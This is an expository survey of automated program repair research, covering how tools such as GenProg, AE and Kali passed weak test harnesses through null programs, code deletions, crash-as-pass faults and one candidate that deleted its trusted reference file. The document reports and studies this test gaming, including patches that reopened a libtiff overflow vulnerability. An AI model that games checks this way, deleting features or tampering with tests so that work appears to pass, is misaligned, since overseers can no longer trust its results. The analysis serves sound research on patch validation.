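Both faults let a program that immediately returns 0 pass the tests. As a replacement for php, it ignores the test script and returns 0, so the harness records a pass even though no test started. As a replacement for a libtiff tool, it ignores the image and returns the exit code that the script expects. Long notes that AE, like GenProg, would accept it as a fix for any bug in either program. Since it passes the whole libtiff suite, the five scripts that check more than an exit code must also accept a run that does nothing.

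Long found that the ManyBugs set-up accepted the null program as a correct implementation of both php and libtiff. ManyBugs is a set of 185 bugs meant to give researchers a common basis for comparing repair tools. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues argue in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* that such a benchmark needs a deterministic way of deciding whether a tool has repaired a bug. A deterministic check makes results repeatable, but it can be wrong in the same way every time, and the ManyBugs check passes the null program on every run.

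Le Goues (2014) explains in *ManyBugs/README* how the benchmark runs its tests. A script called `test.sh` takes the name of one test and returns 0 if the program passes or another number if it fails. A small C program stops any test that uses too much processor time and reports it as a failure. This catches infinite loops but not programs that finish too soon.

The README also explains how the benchmark identifies the tests that expose a bug. Its developers ran the suite on the buggy version and on the version with the human fix. They took a test to expose the bug if only the buggy version failed it, and left out any test that both versions failed. This procedure can accept a script that reads only an exit code, because the script just has to return different results for two particular programs, both written by people trying to make them work.

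GenProg had a similar safeguard. Weimer describes a "sanity check" to confirm that the unpatched program compiles, passes all the tests unrelated to the bug and fails all the tests for the bug. The check caught a large fraction of the team's early difficulties in reproducing bugs. It could not catch the faults in php and libtiff because it never runs a program that ought to fail every test. Testing whether the empty program can pass, a question Weimer raised later, would have exposed both faults with one run per program.

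### The benchmark developers' response

The website *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* responds directly to the audit. Its authors say they relied heavily on tests written by each project's developers because they did not know the projects well enough to capture the developers' intentions perfectly. They acknowledge evidence that some test suites are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, and single out libtiff's as particularly weak. They also thank Qi and colleagues and direct readers to the audit's alternative harnesses, which add checks on the output.

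This is a reasonable defence of what happened with libtiff. Someone from outside the project who strengthens its tests has to decide which differences in an image matter, and might get it wrong. The website describes the additional checks as based on the auditors' "intuitions and insights" about what the programs should do, which is a fair caution. But it takes very little knowledge of libtiff to reject a tool that writes no image.

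The defence doesn't cover php. The php developers had written tests that could detect wrong output, and the fault was in how GenProg's harness ran them.

The GenProg team defines a repair as a patch that makes the program pass a set of test cases. Most of the libtiff patches meet that definition because the developers' scripts returned success, so the dispute over them is partly about what "repair" should mean. The implausible php patches don't meet even this definition, because they failed test cases and the harness recorded the failures as passes.

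In 2017 Le Goues, Brun, Forrest and Weimer published a two-page note, *Clarifications on the Construction and Use of the ManyBugs Benchmark*. The note describes feedback from Long and Rinard and the improvements that followed, according to its abstract in the *Publications* list of LASER, a software engineering laboratory at the University of Massachusetts. It also includes results from other harnesses, according to the benchmark website. Long's thesis came out a few months later, but its chapter on the audit draws on earlier papers, so its finding about the null program may apply to ManyBugs before those improvements.

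### Research that relied on the original counts

By the time of the audit, researchers had been building on GenProg's 2012 results for three years. In the papers on GenProg and AE, GenProg's developers had asked why the tool could fix bugs with much simpler patches than people wrote. Qi and colleagues explain that most of the simple patches didn't fix the bugs, and that people wrote complex patches because the bugs required them.

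The comparison between RSRepair and GenProg also has to be reinterpreted. In RSRepair's published evaluation, random search found patches faster and with fewer trials than genetic search. But 15 of the 24 bugs were in libtiff, and the audit found no plausible RSRepair patch for 14 of those. For much of the benchmark, then, the experiment compared how quickly the two searches could get an acceptable exit code. Random search may still be as good as genetic search at finding real repairs, but these results are weak evidence for that.

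Another study had asked developers maintenance questions about code patched by GenProg and code patched by humans. For a subset of the GenProg patches, the developers answered as accurately as they did for the human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that the study gives no indication that any participant noticed an incorrect patch, and question what it means for a wrong patch to be easy to maintain.

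In a later experiment, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) gave 40 developers debugging tasks on nine real Java bugs. In some sessions the developers had only the project's tests, and in others they also had a suggested patch that passed all of them. A correct suggestion from a repair tool greatly increased the odds that a developer would fix the bug. A "deceptive" one, which passed the tests but didn't do what the program was meant to do, reduced the odds by 65%. The deceptive patches had passed tests that reported their results properly, so they were at least as good as the php patches that GenProg's harness accepted by mistake.

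## Reading individual patches: early exits, missing output and deleted code

The clearest examples of what a patch can do to a program when the check is weak come from GenProg's first experiments, in 2009, because many of the programs were small Unix tools that each did one job. Long worked out what each of the nine incorrect patches does to its program.

The table lists seven of the nine and how often the search succeeded. The success rates come from *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010). The paper applied GenProg's method to assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces, and compared the results with those for C source code. Each program typically had five passing tests and one failing test. The comparison left out two programs, flex and atris, because their testing set-up didn't isolate runaway candidates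 well enough.

| Program | What the program does after the 2009 patch | Tests that read only the exit code | Successful runs per 100, C source | Successful runs per 100, assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniq | Treats every input file as empty | All | 100 | 75 |
| look-u | Reads an option such as `-d` as the name of the input file | All | 99 | 60 |
| look-s | Exits before printing any result | All | 100 | 98 |
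| units | Loses its table of units after one unknown unit | None reported | 7 | 2 |
| deroff | Drops the rest of the line after certain commands | The failing test | 97 | 1 |
| nullhttpd | Answers every POST request with an error | None reported | 36 | 1 |
| indent | Often stops at an opening brace | The failing test | 7 | 1 |

### Early exits and lost text

The program uniq copies its input to its output, dropping any line that repeats the line before it. GenProg's patch is equivalent to deleting one statement, `*buf++ = c`, which stores each character as the program reads it. Without that statement, uniq behaves as if the input file were empty. It still returns the expected exit code, which is all the test scripts check.

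Comparing the output would have exposed this patch. Long classes it as implausible. (The thesis also describes all nine wrong patches as plausible, so its summary and its entry for uniq conflict.)

The program `look` finds the lines in a sorted file that begin with a given string. It repeatedly computes the midpoint of the remaining range, `(top+bot)/2`, and continues searching in one half. GenProg's patch for look-s replaces the midpoint calculation with `exit(0)`. If the input file exists, the patched program ends without printing anything, whether or not the file contains a matching line.

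The scripts for look-s also read only the exit code. A script that compared the printed text with the expected text would still have accepted the patch, because the correct output for every test in the suite, passing or failing, was empty. The patch is therefore plausible. Rejecting it would have required both a test with a string that occurs in the file and a check on what look prints. Asking Weimer's first question, whether the empty program can pass, would have revealed the gap.

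In deroff and indent, the failing test is the only one that checks just the exit code. The deroff program strips formatting commands from a document and leaves the plain text. After a command such as `\L`, it should read the next character as a delimiter, skip to the next occurrence of that delimiter, and continue from there. The patch removes the assignment that records the delimiter, so the program never recognises the closing one and discards the rest of the line.

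The failing test can't detect the lost text. Long reports no such weakness in deroff's other tests, so those tests presumably compare output and would have failed a patch that stopped the program from printing anything. That would explain why deroff lost only one feature while uniq lost all of them.

The patch for indent, a program that reformats C source code, inserts a return statement. In many cases the patched program exits after reading an opening brace and loses the rest of the file. GenProg's developers had described the same patch as removing the handling of C comments that are not C++ comments, but Long ran the patched program and found no comment that it handled wrongly. Even a one-line patch to a familiar benchmark can evidently be misread.

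Some patches in this group were accepted for reasons other than an exit-code check. The program units, which converts between units of measurement, has a buffer overflow that lets a long input overwrite neighbouring memory. The patch leaves the overflow in place and clears the table of units whenever a user enters an unknown unit, so every later conversion fails. In atris, a Tetris game, the patch removes an overflow by deleting the call that builds the name of the settings file. The game then tries to open a file whose name is whatever happened to be in memory.

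The success rates are consistent with weak checks making "repairs" easy to find. GenProg succeeded in at least 99 of 100 runs on the three programs whose tests all read only the exit code. In assembly code, those three programs had success rates of 60 to 98%, and no other program exceeded 2%. They are also the three shortest programs, so the size of the search could account for some of the difference. Size is unlikely to explain all of it, because units has only about 10% more lines of C than look-s, yet its success rate was 7% instead of 100%. But seven programs are too few to separate the two explanations, and indent had a low success rate despite a weak failing test. Schulte and colleagues left a careful evaluation of repair quality to future work.

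### Most plausible patches only delete

The implausible php and libtiff patches in the 2012 archive mostly show that the checks were broken. The plausible patches reveal more about the search, because broken checks don't explain why they passed. Qi and colleagues read each plausible patch to see whether it amounted to a functionality deletion, which they defined as removing a single line or block of code, or inserting a single return or exit statement. The table combines their counts with their verdicts on correctness.

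| System | Plausible patches | Equivalent to a functionality deletion | Correct, among the deletions | Correct, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 (95%) | 5 of 104 | 0 of 6 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 (84%) | 4 of 37 | 0 of 7 |
| AE | 27 | 22 (81%) | 2 of 22 | 1 of 5 |

Many of these patches look more complicated than they are. AE's analysis for recognising equivalent patches uses only shallow criteria, such as identical text or code that can never run. According to Qi and colleagues, nothing in the AE paper suggests that AE's developers had noticed how many of the patches were deletions.

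A patch that deletes code can be correct. Across the three systems, 11 of 163 deletions (7%) were correct, compared with 1 of 18 other patches (6%). All 11 are for two bugs, and the developers had deleted the same code for both. One is the python change that dropped two-digit years, and the other removes an obsolete check in php.

A wrong deletion often passes because the failing test is the only one that uses a feature, so removing the feature removes the failure without making any other test fail. To find out how much deletion alone could achieve, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that can only delete a statement, insert a return, or force a condition to be always true or always false. With corrected harnesses, Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, the same totals as AE and higher than GenProg's.

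### A deleted overflow check in libtiff

One of the plausible deletions reopened a known security hole. The libtiff function `TIFFFetchData` reads values from an image file and calculates their total size by multiplying the number of values by the size of each in bytes. If the file specifies an enormous number of values, the product is too large for its variable and wraps round to a small number.

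With a 32-bit variable, for example, 1,073,741,825 values of 4 bytes each come to 4,294,967,300 bytes, which wraps round to 4. If a file specifies that many values, a program that doesn't check for the overflow treats them as taking up only 4 bytes. The usual safeguard is to divide the total by the size of one value and check that the result matches the original count. Here 4 / 4 is 1, not 1,073,741,825, so the program should reject the file.

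The buggy version of libtiff divided the count by the size and compared the result with the total. For ten 2-byte values, it compared 10 / 2 = 5 with 20 and rejected a valid image. The developers corrected the formula to divide the total by the size and compare the result with the count, so the program now compares 20 / 2 with 10.

All the plausible GenProg and AE patches instead remove the overflow check or the entire condition that contains it. The patched program loads good images again, but it also loads malicious ones. This brings back CVE-2006-2025, a publicly catalogued vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run their own code. The buggy version would have rejected the file in the example above, so the patches make the program less secure.

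These patches passed because libtiff's test suite had no image that triggers an overflow. Most of its test scripts check only the exit code, but comparing outputs would not have exposed the patches, which gave the right output on every image in the suite. Long obtained an existing image that demonstrates the flaw, and it exposed the GenProg and AE patches, including those that the same tools later produced for ManyBugs.

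Other plausible patches pass because of equally specific gaps in the tests. The compression program gzip mishandled the argument `-`, which makes it read from standard input, when `-` was not the first argument. AE's patch makes gzip read the named file a second time instead. Given one archive containing "hello" and another containing "world", the patched program prints "hello" twice. The suite includes a test for this argument, but the test supplies the same file by name and through standard input, so the mistake doesn't change the output.

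Another gzip bug causes an endless loop on a malformed archive. Most of GenProg's patches for it work only because the test suite sets an environment variable that fills newly allocated memory with a non-zero value. In normal use the variable is unset, and gzip still hangs on the archive even with these patches.

### When a deletion does no visible harm

GenProg's developers argue that deleting functionality doesn't always matter. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, describe a patch for openldap, a directory server that an attacker could shut down with a very large request tag. GenProg removed the faulty loop that handled large tags, so the patched server only accepts tags up to 127. The openldap developers' fix kept the larger range, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

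Le Goues and colleagues also recall an experiment with a web server running a vulnerable version of php. One GenProg patch fixed the vulnerability but disabled single-character replacement in text. When the team replayed past traffic, including 12,000 php requests, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They conclude that deleting a rarely used feature may be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available.

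This is a fair point about openldap, where the list of defined tags is enough to decide the question. Replayed traffic is weaker evidence because it mainly shows how a patch affects ordinary users, and an attacker chooses inputs that ordinary users never send. Replaying a year of normal images through the patched libtiff would probably reveal nothing wrong with it.

### Checks on properties of the output

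Some tests read the output but check only one property of it. Weimer gives an example from a trial of GenProg at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The tests for a sorting program required the output to be in sorted order, and GenProg's fix was to always output the empty set.

The empty output passes because a list is in order when no item is greater than the one after it, and an empty list has no items to compare. A program that always prints the single number 7 would pass too, as would one that prints 7 once for each number in the input. A full check must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

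Weimer adds that more tests led to a better repair. More inputs alone could not have improved it, because an empty list counts as sorted whatever the input. The new tests must have checked something else, such as the exact output expected for a particular input.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells this story in a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms. It cites Weimer's account, agrees with it, and adds that the original program sorted correctly some of the time. If so, the "repair" made the program worse, since the repaired version never sorted correctly.

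### The deleted reference file

The two accounts differ more on a second incident. In Weimer's version, the tests compared a file called `your-output.txt` with one called `trusted-output.txt`, and GenProg's fix was to delete the trusted file and output nothing. In the version by Lehman and colleagues, programs scored higher the closer their output was to the target files. After several generations, many candidates that were still clearly broken suddenly had perfect scores. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the test code then gave it and all its peers perfect scores.

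These versions imply different faults in the test code. If the comparison treats a missing file as an empty one, a program that prints nothing passes, which fits Weimer's version. But a peer that printed something would still fail, so for every peer to get a perfect score, the test code would have to treat a failed comparison as a perfect match.

Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 assembly-code paper by Schulte and colleagues as their source, but that paper doesn't mention a deleted file, and it describes a different score, a weighted count of passed tests. It is still broadly consistent with their account. Schulte and colleagues warn that a mutated program could run arbitrary code, and they tested candidates inside a virtual machine to protect the host computer. Some candidates ignored the usual signals to stop. But a virtual machine would not protect a reference file stored inside it unless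 the harness restored the file before each test.

Comparing output with a trusted file is normally one of the strongest checks. It failed here because the candidate program could change that file, much as the patched php interpreter could interfere with its own test script. Keeping the file where the program under test can't write to it prevents this.

### Programs that slept

Both accounts also mention the programs that slept forever. These stayed within a limit on processor time but would have exceeded a limit on elapsed time.

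Weimer lists the sleeping programs among the hazards of running untrusted candidates, along with programs that killed the shell that started them or sent so many emails that Amazon's cloud service suspected spam. He doesn't say that GenProg accepted any of these programs as a repair. Lehman and colleagues present the sleeping programs as an example of a badly specified score. They write that changing the score or restricting the programs eventually produced improved programs "in all cases". Weimer's slides report such an improvement for the sorting program, but not for the sleeping programs or the deleted file.

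The two accounts are not independent, because Weimer, Forrest and Schulte are all co-authors of the 2018 collection. Its organisers used mailing lists to ask for first-hand stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. They chose these as a "greatest hits" collection, so it can't show how often such things happen. The accounts also come without the patches or the test code, which makes them harder to check than the php and libtiff results.

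These stories are good evidence that a search can exploit a particular kind of gap in its tests. Readers have to take the least on trust in the sorting story, since they can confirm for themselves that an empty list passes a test for sortedness. The deleted-file story depends on details of test code that the two accounts describe differently.

A check that requires only that an output file exist would be weaker than any of these, since an empty file would satisfy it. This is a deduction from how the check works. Neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues describe a repair search that passed such a check, and Long's case studies don't include one.

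### Code-removal patches for Java

All the patches so far come from GenProg and its relatives, mostly on a few C programs. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) covers a much wider range of software. It draws its failed builds from an archive of 14,132 failed Travis CI builds across 1,609 Java projects. Travis CI is a service that compiles and tests a project when its developers submit a change.

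The researchers reran the 4,105 builds in which exactly one test had failed or crashed. More than half were no longer usable. Several tests now failed in 1,084 builds, 635 builds no longer compiled, 393 passed every test and 75 ran out of time. That left 1,918 builds, 949 with a failed assertion (a check written into the test) and 969 with a crash.

The team then ran jKali, a Java version of Kali, on each build and let it search for every passing patch instead of stopping at the first. jKali can remove or skip code but can't add an exception handler, so the study doesn't cover patches that catch and discard exceptions. It found 129 patches for 52 builds. The researchers counted a patch as correct if it was identical or equivalent to the developers' fix, and classified the rest by why they passed the tests.

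| Why the patch passed | Builds with a failed assertion | Builds with a crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch was correct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak test suite | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| Buggy test | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Rotten test | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Flaky test | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 28 | 24 | 52 |

This classification calls a test suite weak if better assertions or additional tests would have made it reject the patch. In one build, a test sent a web request and checked only the reply's status code, the web's equivalent of an exit code. The patch deleted the line that attached the headers to the request. The reply then had the expected status code, and no test checked for the headers. The category covers missing inputs as well as missing checks, so the count of 24 doesn't show how many patches a stronger oracle alone would have stopped.

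One buggy test expected a vehicle's report to give a speed of 10, when the right value was 0. The test compared the expected and actual reports using the program's own equality method. jKali deleted the line in that method that returns "false", so any two reports counted as equal and the test passed. The assertion still ran, but it relied on code that jKali was free to change.

A rotten test contains an assertion that doesn't run, so the test passes without checking what it appears to check. Ginelli and colleagues found tests that patches had made rotten. One test examined the "priority" field of a data record, but only if the record had that field. The program crashed during the test when the field was present. The patch deleted the line that adds the field, so the test skipped the faulty step and passed. The test framework reports a pass whether an assertion succeeded or never ran.

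A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the program. In one build, jKali's patch changed code that the failing test never executed. The test could fail only through an occasional timeout, and it happened to pass on the next run, so the patch appeared to have fixed it. Better assertions would not help here, because the result did not depend on the patch. Running the failing test several times before accepting a patch would catch many of these cases.

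Weak suites accounted for 15 of the 24 patched builds with a crash (63%) and 9 of the 28 with a failed assertion (32%). The difference could be because deleting the line that crashes is often enough to pass a test that checks little else, but the numbers are small.

The study also suggests that code-removal patches are less common than the C results imply. jKali found one for 2.7% of the builds, while Kali found plausible patches for 26% of the bugs in GenProg's benchmark. Ginelli and colleagues attribute the higher rates in earlier studies to small samples and to the way benchmarks select bugs. In 50 of the 52 builds where a jKali deletion passed the tests, the patch was wrong.

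Comparing patches with the developers' fix may be too strict a standard for correctness. Le Goues and colleagues argue that it is, because a bug can have many valid fixes. But many patches would have to be misjudged to change the overall result, and in 19 of the 52 builds the program wasn't what needed fixing, since the developers got the build to pass by correcting the test or its data.

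## Experiments that change what the tests check

Researchers have to change the tests and run the search again to learn what it would have found under a better check, because reading accepted patches can't show this.

### GenProg with stricter scripts and extra tests

Qi and colleagues repeated every GenProg run in the 2012 archive that had ended in an incorrect patch, using the same bug and random seed. Only five of the 414 archived patches were correct, so they repeated nearly all the runs that had reported a repair.

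The team made the checks stricter and added inputs. The php harness now ran the test script correctly and reported its result. The 73 libtiff scripts that had checked only the exit code now compared the output image, the data stored alongside it, or both, with the correct version. The gmp scripts now checked the whole output. The extra inputs came from tests the team had written to expose each plausible but wrong patch.

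Long describes two of these tests for php. One concerns `fstat`, which returns information about an open file. A php program can define its own class for handling files, and `fstat` should then call that class. The bug corrupted memory when php converted the values that the class returned. Every plausible GenProg and AE patch removed the call or the conversion, so `fstat` did nothing on such files. The new test checks what `fstat` normally returns, which no existing test did.

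The other bug made php crash because the same resource could appear twice in a list of things to free. The patches stopped adding the resource to the list, so php never freed it. Such a leak doesn't change what a short test prints, but the new test allocates and frees four million sockets, which makes the patched php run out of memory.

With all these changes in place, GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, one in libtiff and one in lighttpd. All 13 were plausible but wrong. The team wrote two more tests to expose them and ran GenProg again, and it found no patches.

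The checks and the inputs changed together, so the drop to zero cannot be attributed to either one alone. The archived patches allow a rough division. Of the 55 bugs that GenProg had reportedly repaired, 37 had no patch that gave the right output on the original inputs, so stricter checks alone would have rejected every patch GenProg had found for them. Another 16 had plausible patches but no correct one, and rejecting those would have required new inputs. The remaining two had a correct patch. The division is rough because it covers only patches that GenProg had already found. With corrected checks and the old inputs, the search would have continued and might have found plausible but wrong patches for some of the 37.

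Each extra test also targeted a patch that GenProg had already produced, so the tests were not a neutral sample of what a better suite would contain. A developer who strengthened the suite in advance would probably have stopped fewer patches.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why GenProg found no correct patches once the wrong ones were ruled out. The search space may contain no correct patch for these bugs, or the search may be too weak to find one, since a score based on a single failing test gives it almost no guidance.

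Their figures favour the first explanation. SPR's richer search space has correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's space. GenProg had already found correct patches for two bugs, so there are few known cases left for a better search to find. GenProg can use only existing lines of code, and they also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human developers, which found that existing lines were enough to build only 3 to 17% of the changes. However, an empty result can't rule out the second explanation, and a later experiment on small programs gives it some support.

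### What happened when one php fault was fixed

GenProg's reported php repairs fell from 28 to 20 in ManyBugs, and this comparison comes closer to isolating a single change. The harness no longer counted crashes as passes but otherwise worked much as before, and Le Goues and colleagues produced their baseline results in the same operating environment as in 2012.

Nobody designed this as an experiment, and the fall of eight is a net figure. When a harness starts to reject crashes, the search moves on to other candidates, and one that forces an exit with code 0 would still pass. GenProg may therefore have relied on crashes for more than eight bugs and found other patches that passed for some of them. The runs were also new, so chance could explain part of the difference.

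In ManyBugs, the patched php interpreter still ran its own test script because Le Goues and colleagues kept php's default testing framework to stay consistent with its developers' intent. They acknowledge that setting up, running and cleaning up after a test all depend on the interpreter "working at least in part as expected". That assumption is safe when a programmer has just edited php, but not when a search is trying thousands of edits to it.

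### Kali, a repair tool that can only delete

If a tool that does not try to write new logic passes the tests as often as a real repair tool, passing them is poor evidence that a tool can repair programs. Kali, the deletion-only system, serves as such a control. When it inserts a return statement, it tries both 0 and −1 in functions that return an integer, and uses a null pointer in functions that return a pointer.

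Kali ranks statements by how many failing tests execute them. It breaks ties by preferring statements that fewer passing tests execute, then those that run later in the failing tests. It keeps the top 500 and tries all changes to conditions first, then returns, then removals. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, while the earlier systems appear to have had tens of thousands. Kali usually finds its patch within tens of minutes.

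Qi and colleagues ran Kali with the corrected harness and scripts but without the extra tests. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs, but correct patches for only three of them. Two of the correct patches delete code that the developers also deleted. The third fixes a php function that joins two strings and wrongly returned nothing when the first was empty. Kali made the function always take the branch for a non-empty first string. That branch also works for an empty string, so the patch behaves exactly like the developers' fix.

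The other 24 bugs show the limits of checking output alone. Correcting the scripts had eliminated the patches that passed because an output was never read, but not those that removed a feature the test suite barely used.

Qi and colleagues conclude that Kali is more effective than GenProg, RSRepair and AE, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Kali searched with corrected scripts, so a patch with wrong output usually failed and the search continued. The other systems had searched with the faulty scripts, and many of their runs ended on an implausible patch before they could reach a plausible one. GenProg might have matched Kali's 27 plausible patches under the same conditions, but its reruns also included the extra tests. The result does show that a system can produce 27 plausible patches without being able to write code.

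Kali's wrong patches still carry some information. The paper classifies 13 of the 24 as changing the same line as the developers' fix, and five more as changing the same function. Qi and colleagues suggest that Kali's patches can help a developer find and understand a bug, though they don't recommend using Kali to repair programs.

### Image files that change from run to run

Libtiff shows why people settle for weak checks. According to Long, some components of libtiff's image files vary between runs without affecting whether the image is correct. The obvious strong check, a byte-by-byte comparison with a stored correct copy, would therefore reject a correct program.

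The strengthened scripts compare only selected elements of each file, so they can miss errors in the rest. Twelve of Kali's libtiff patches passed these scripts. When the researchers examined the outputs by hand, they rejected seven of the patches because each had produced a wrong image on an input in the suite.

Qi and colleagues say that in the GenProg reruns, the same partial scripts did in practice reject every generated patch with incorrect output. A check that is adequate for one search can evidently fail with another, because different edits produce different kinds of wrong output. Long suggests that good image-comparison software would remove the need for manual review. But somebody would have to decide which differences the software should ignore, and a search could then exploit those differences.

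### The same inputs under different oracles

A repair experiment can't easily isolate the effect of the oracle, because changing the check also changes the course of the search. Studies of testing avoid this problem by applying several oracles to the same runs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Assertions as Oracles* uses this design on seven core Java classes and two sample programs. The bugs came from a mutation tool, which makes small artificial changes to code, and the test inputs covered every branch. One oracle was the "null oracle", which detects only the failures that Java's runtime system reports by itself. The other consisted of assertions that other people had already written into the code.

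Li and Offutt (2017), in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, defined ten oracle strategies that differ in how much of the program's state they check and how often, and compared them with two baselines, including one that detects only crashes. They concluded that checking exceptions alone is "not effective at revealing failures". They also found that an oracle doesn't need to check the entire output state. A partial check of the output may therefore be a sensible compromise for an ordinary test suite.

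Test designers tend to think about the number and type of tests. Memon, Banerjee and Nagarajan found in *What Test Oracle Should I Use for Effective GUI Testing?* that the oracle also significantly affects how effective testing is and the resources it requires.

These results probably understate the danger for repair. A mutation tool inserts bugs without regard to the oracle, so even a crash check will catch some of them. A repair search keeps generating candidates until one passes, so any wrong patch it returns is one the oracle missed. A partial check can work well against ordinary bugs and still accept many wrong patches, as the libtiff scripts did with Kali.

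A related experiment applies the idea of the null program to one method at a time, to find code that the tests run but don't check. The experimenter removes the body of a method that at least one test executes, leaving a fixed return value if the method needs one. If the whole suite still passes, testing researchers call the method pseudo-tested.

Coverage doesn't reveal the problem because it measures which code ran, not whether anything checked the result. Le Goues and colleagues report that the php test suite in ManyBugs executes 80% of the statements in the buggy modules. Yet the same set-up accepted the null program in place of php.

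A repair tool can, without lowering its score, delete code in a pseudo-tested method. If the bug makes such a method crash, emptying the method stops the crash without making any other test fail. Kali can do this by inserting a return at the top of a function.

A method can be pseudo-tested because the checks are weak or because no test input makes its effect matter, as in the 2009 tests for `look`. Running the suite once with each method emptied would find these gaps before a repair tool does, but could take a long time on a large project.

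### Repairs checked against formal specifications

Patches for small programs can be checked much more strictly. In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues ran four repair tools on IntroClass, a collection of faulty student solutions to six exercises from an introductory C course, such as finding the median of three numbers or the smallest of four. They wrote a formal specification for each exercise and checked the patches against it.

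A specification for the smallest of four numbers, for instance, could require that the result is one of the four and that none of them is smaller. Without the first requirement, a program that always returned an enormous negative number would pass, much as an empty list passes a test for sortedness.

The researchers translated the patches into C# and used a tool called Pex to look for inputs that break the specification. Pex runs the program, records the conditions that determined its path, and solves altered versions of those conditions to get inputs that follow new paths. An input that breaks the specification proves the patch wrong, but Pex can miss such inputs because it explores only a limited number of paths, so the counts of correct patches below may be slightly too high.

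They also varied the tests that guided the repair. The original suites had 13 to 18 tests per exercise. The larger ones added every combination of inputs within a small range. For the exercise of finding the smallest of four numbers, that meant all 256 ways of choosing the numbers from −2 to 1, and then all 1,296 ways from −3 to 2. A reference solution supplied the right answers. The table totals the results for three of the tools, each with a limit of one hour per program.

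| Tool and number of faulty programs | Tests used in the search | Patches | Patches with no violation found | Searches that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg, 1,143 | Original | 281 | 18 (6%) | 52 |
| GenProg, 1,143 | About 100 or more added | 0 | 0 | 1,143 |
| GenProg, 1,143 | About 1,000 or more added | 0 | 0 | 1,143 |
| Nopol, 297 | Original | 29 | 6 (21%) | 8 |
| Nopol, 297 | About 100 or more added | 8 | 6 (75%) | 6 |
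| Nopol, 297 | About 1,000 or more added | 8 | 6 (75%) | 6 |
| Angelix, 232 | Original | 81 | 17 (21%) | 16 |
| Angelix, 232 | About 100 or more added | 28 | 23 (82%) | 48 |
| Angelix, 232 | About 1,000 or more added | 2 | 1 (50%) | 122 |

The paper's text lists 111 patches and 41 fixes for Angelix, but those totals combine the results for all three suites. The fourth tool, AutoFix, generates its own tests from the specification and produced no correct patches.

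With the original tests, most of the patches each tool returned were wrong. Of GenProg's 18 correct patches, 8 fixed only errors in the text that the program reads or prints. An earlier study had reported that GenProg repaired 287 of 778 bugs in IntroClass, with patches that passed 68.7% of independent tests. A patch that fails even one valid test is wrong, so patches can pass most tests on average even if very few of them are correct.

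These tests compare answers, so the larger suites add inputs without changing the oracle. For Nopol, which repairs faulty conditions, the extra inputs removed 21 wrong patches and left the number of correct ones unchanged. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which Smith and colleagues likewise found that using stronger suites during repair gave better results on held-out tests.

Zemín and colleagues conclude that more tests reduce the number of wrong patches without producing more fixes. Their figures for Angelix, which uses a constraint solver to construct new expressions, are more encouraging. With the first set of added tests, its correct patches rose from 17 to 23. On the smallest-of-four exercise, it returned 31 patches with the original suite, none correct, and 9 with the added tests, all correct. The added tests probably ruled out the wrong expressions the solver had been choosing.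 With the next, larger suite, Angelix produced only one correct patch, and more than half its searches ran out of time.

GenProg had found correct patches for 18 student programs, so its search space contained a correct patch for each. With the larger test suites, it found none of these patches within an hour. The obstacle was therefore the search, or the time it spent running tests, rather than a lack of correct patches in the search space. It is uncertain whether this also explains the results of GenProg's reruns on larger programs such as php and libtiff, which are thousands of times larger than the student programs and have bugs that are harder to fix with existing code.

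Translating patches into another language could introduce or remove errors. To guard against this, a later assessment described by Wu and colleagues replays each counterexample from Pex on the patched method in its original language. It too found that larger test suites could reduce the number of correct repairs under a fixed budget.

### Valid patches that stronger checks reject

Few real projects have formal specifications, so researchers often use differential testing instead, which runs the patched program and the developers' fixed version on the same inputs and looks for differences. One such method, random testing with ground truth, generated tests for 638 patches of Java bugs. According to Wu and colleagues, it exposed 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong (72%). It also flagged 16 of the 257 labelled correct. On inspection, ten of these were wrong and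 six were valid. The valid patches differed from the developers' version because of inputs the program was never meant to handle, or because of imperfections or optimisations in the developers' version.

Six false alarms among 247 correct patches are few, given how many wrong patches were caught. Other recent audits suggest that false alarms can be more common, or at least harder to count. In PatchDiff, a 2026 audit of patches by language models, reviewers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. SWE-ABS, another audit, strengthened the tests for 500 tasks and then had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of them, because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch.

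During an actual repair, nobody has the developers' fix to compare with, so a tool needs another source of extra checks. UnsatGuided, an extension of Nopol, generates tests from the buggy program's behaviour. These tests help preserve what already works, and in 16 of 19 relevant cases they reduced a patch's damage to other behaviour. They can also preserve the bug, and incomplete fixes became better in two cases and worse in two.

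Opad adds test inputs but keeps a weak oracle that checks only for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches (75%), so such an oracle can usefully supplement existing tests. But building Opad into the repair system SPR led to just one more correctly repaired bug, as SPR still has to find a correct patch after a wrong one is rejected.

PATCH-SIM assumes that a correct patch should change the failing runs more than the passing ones. In its first evaluation, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of 29 correct ones. It also rejected 16 of 194 patches written by human developers, because a valid repair sometimes restructures the code. In a later reassessment on other patches, it rejected 3 of 10 correct ones.

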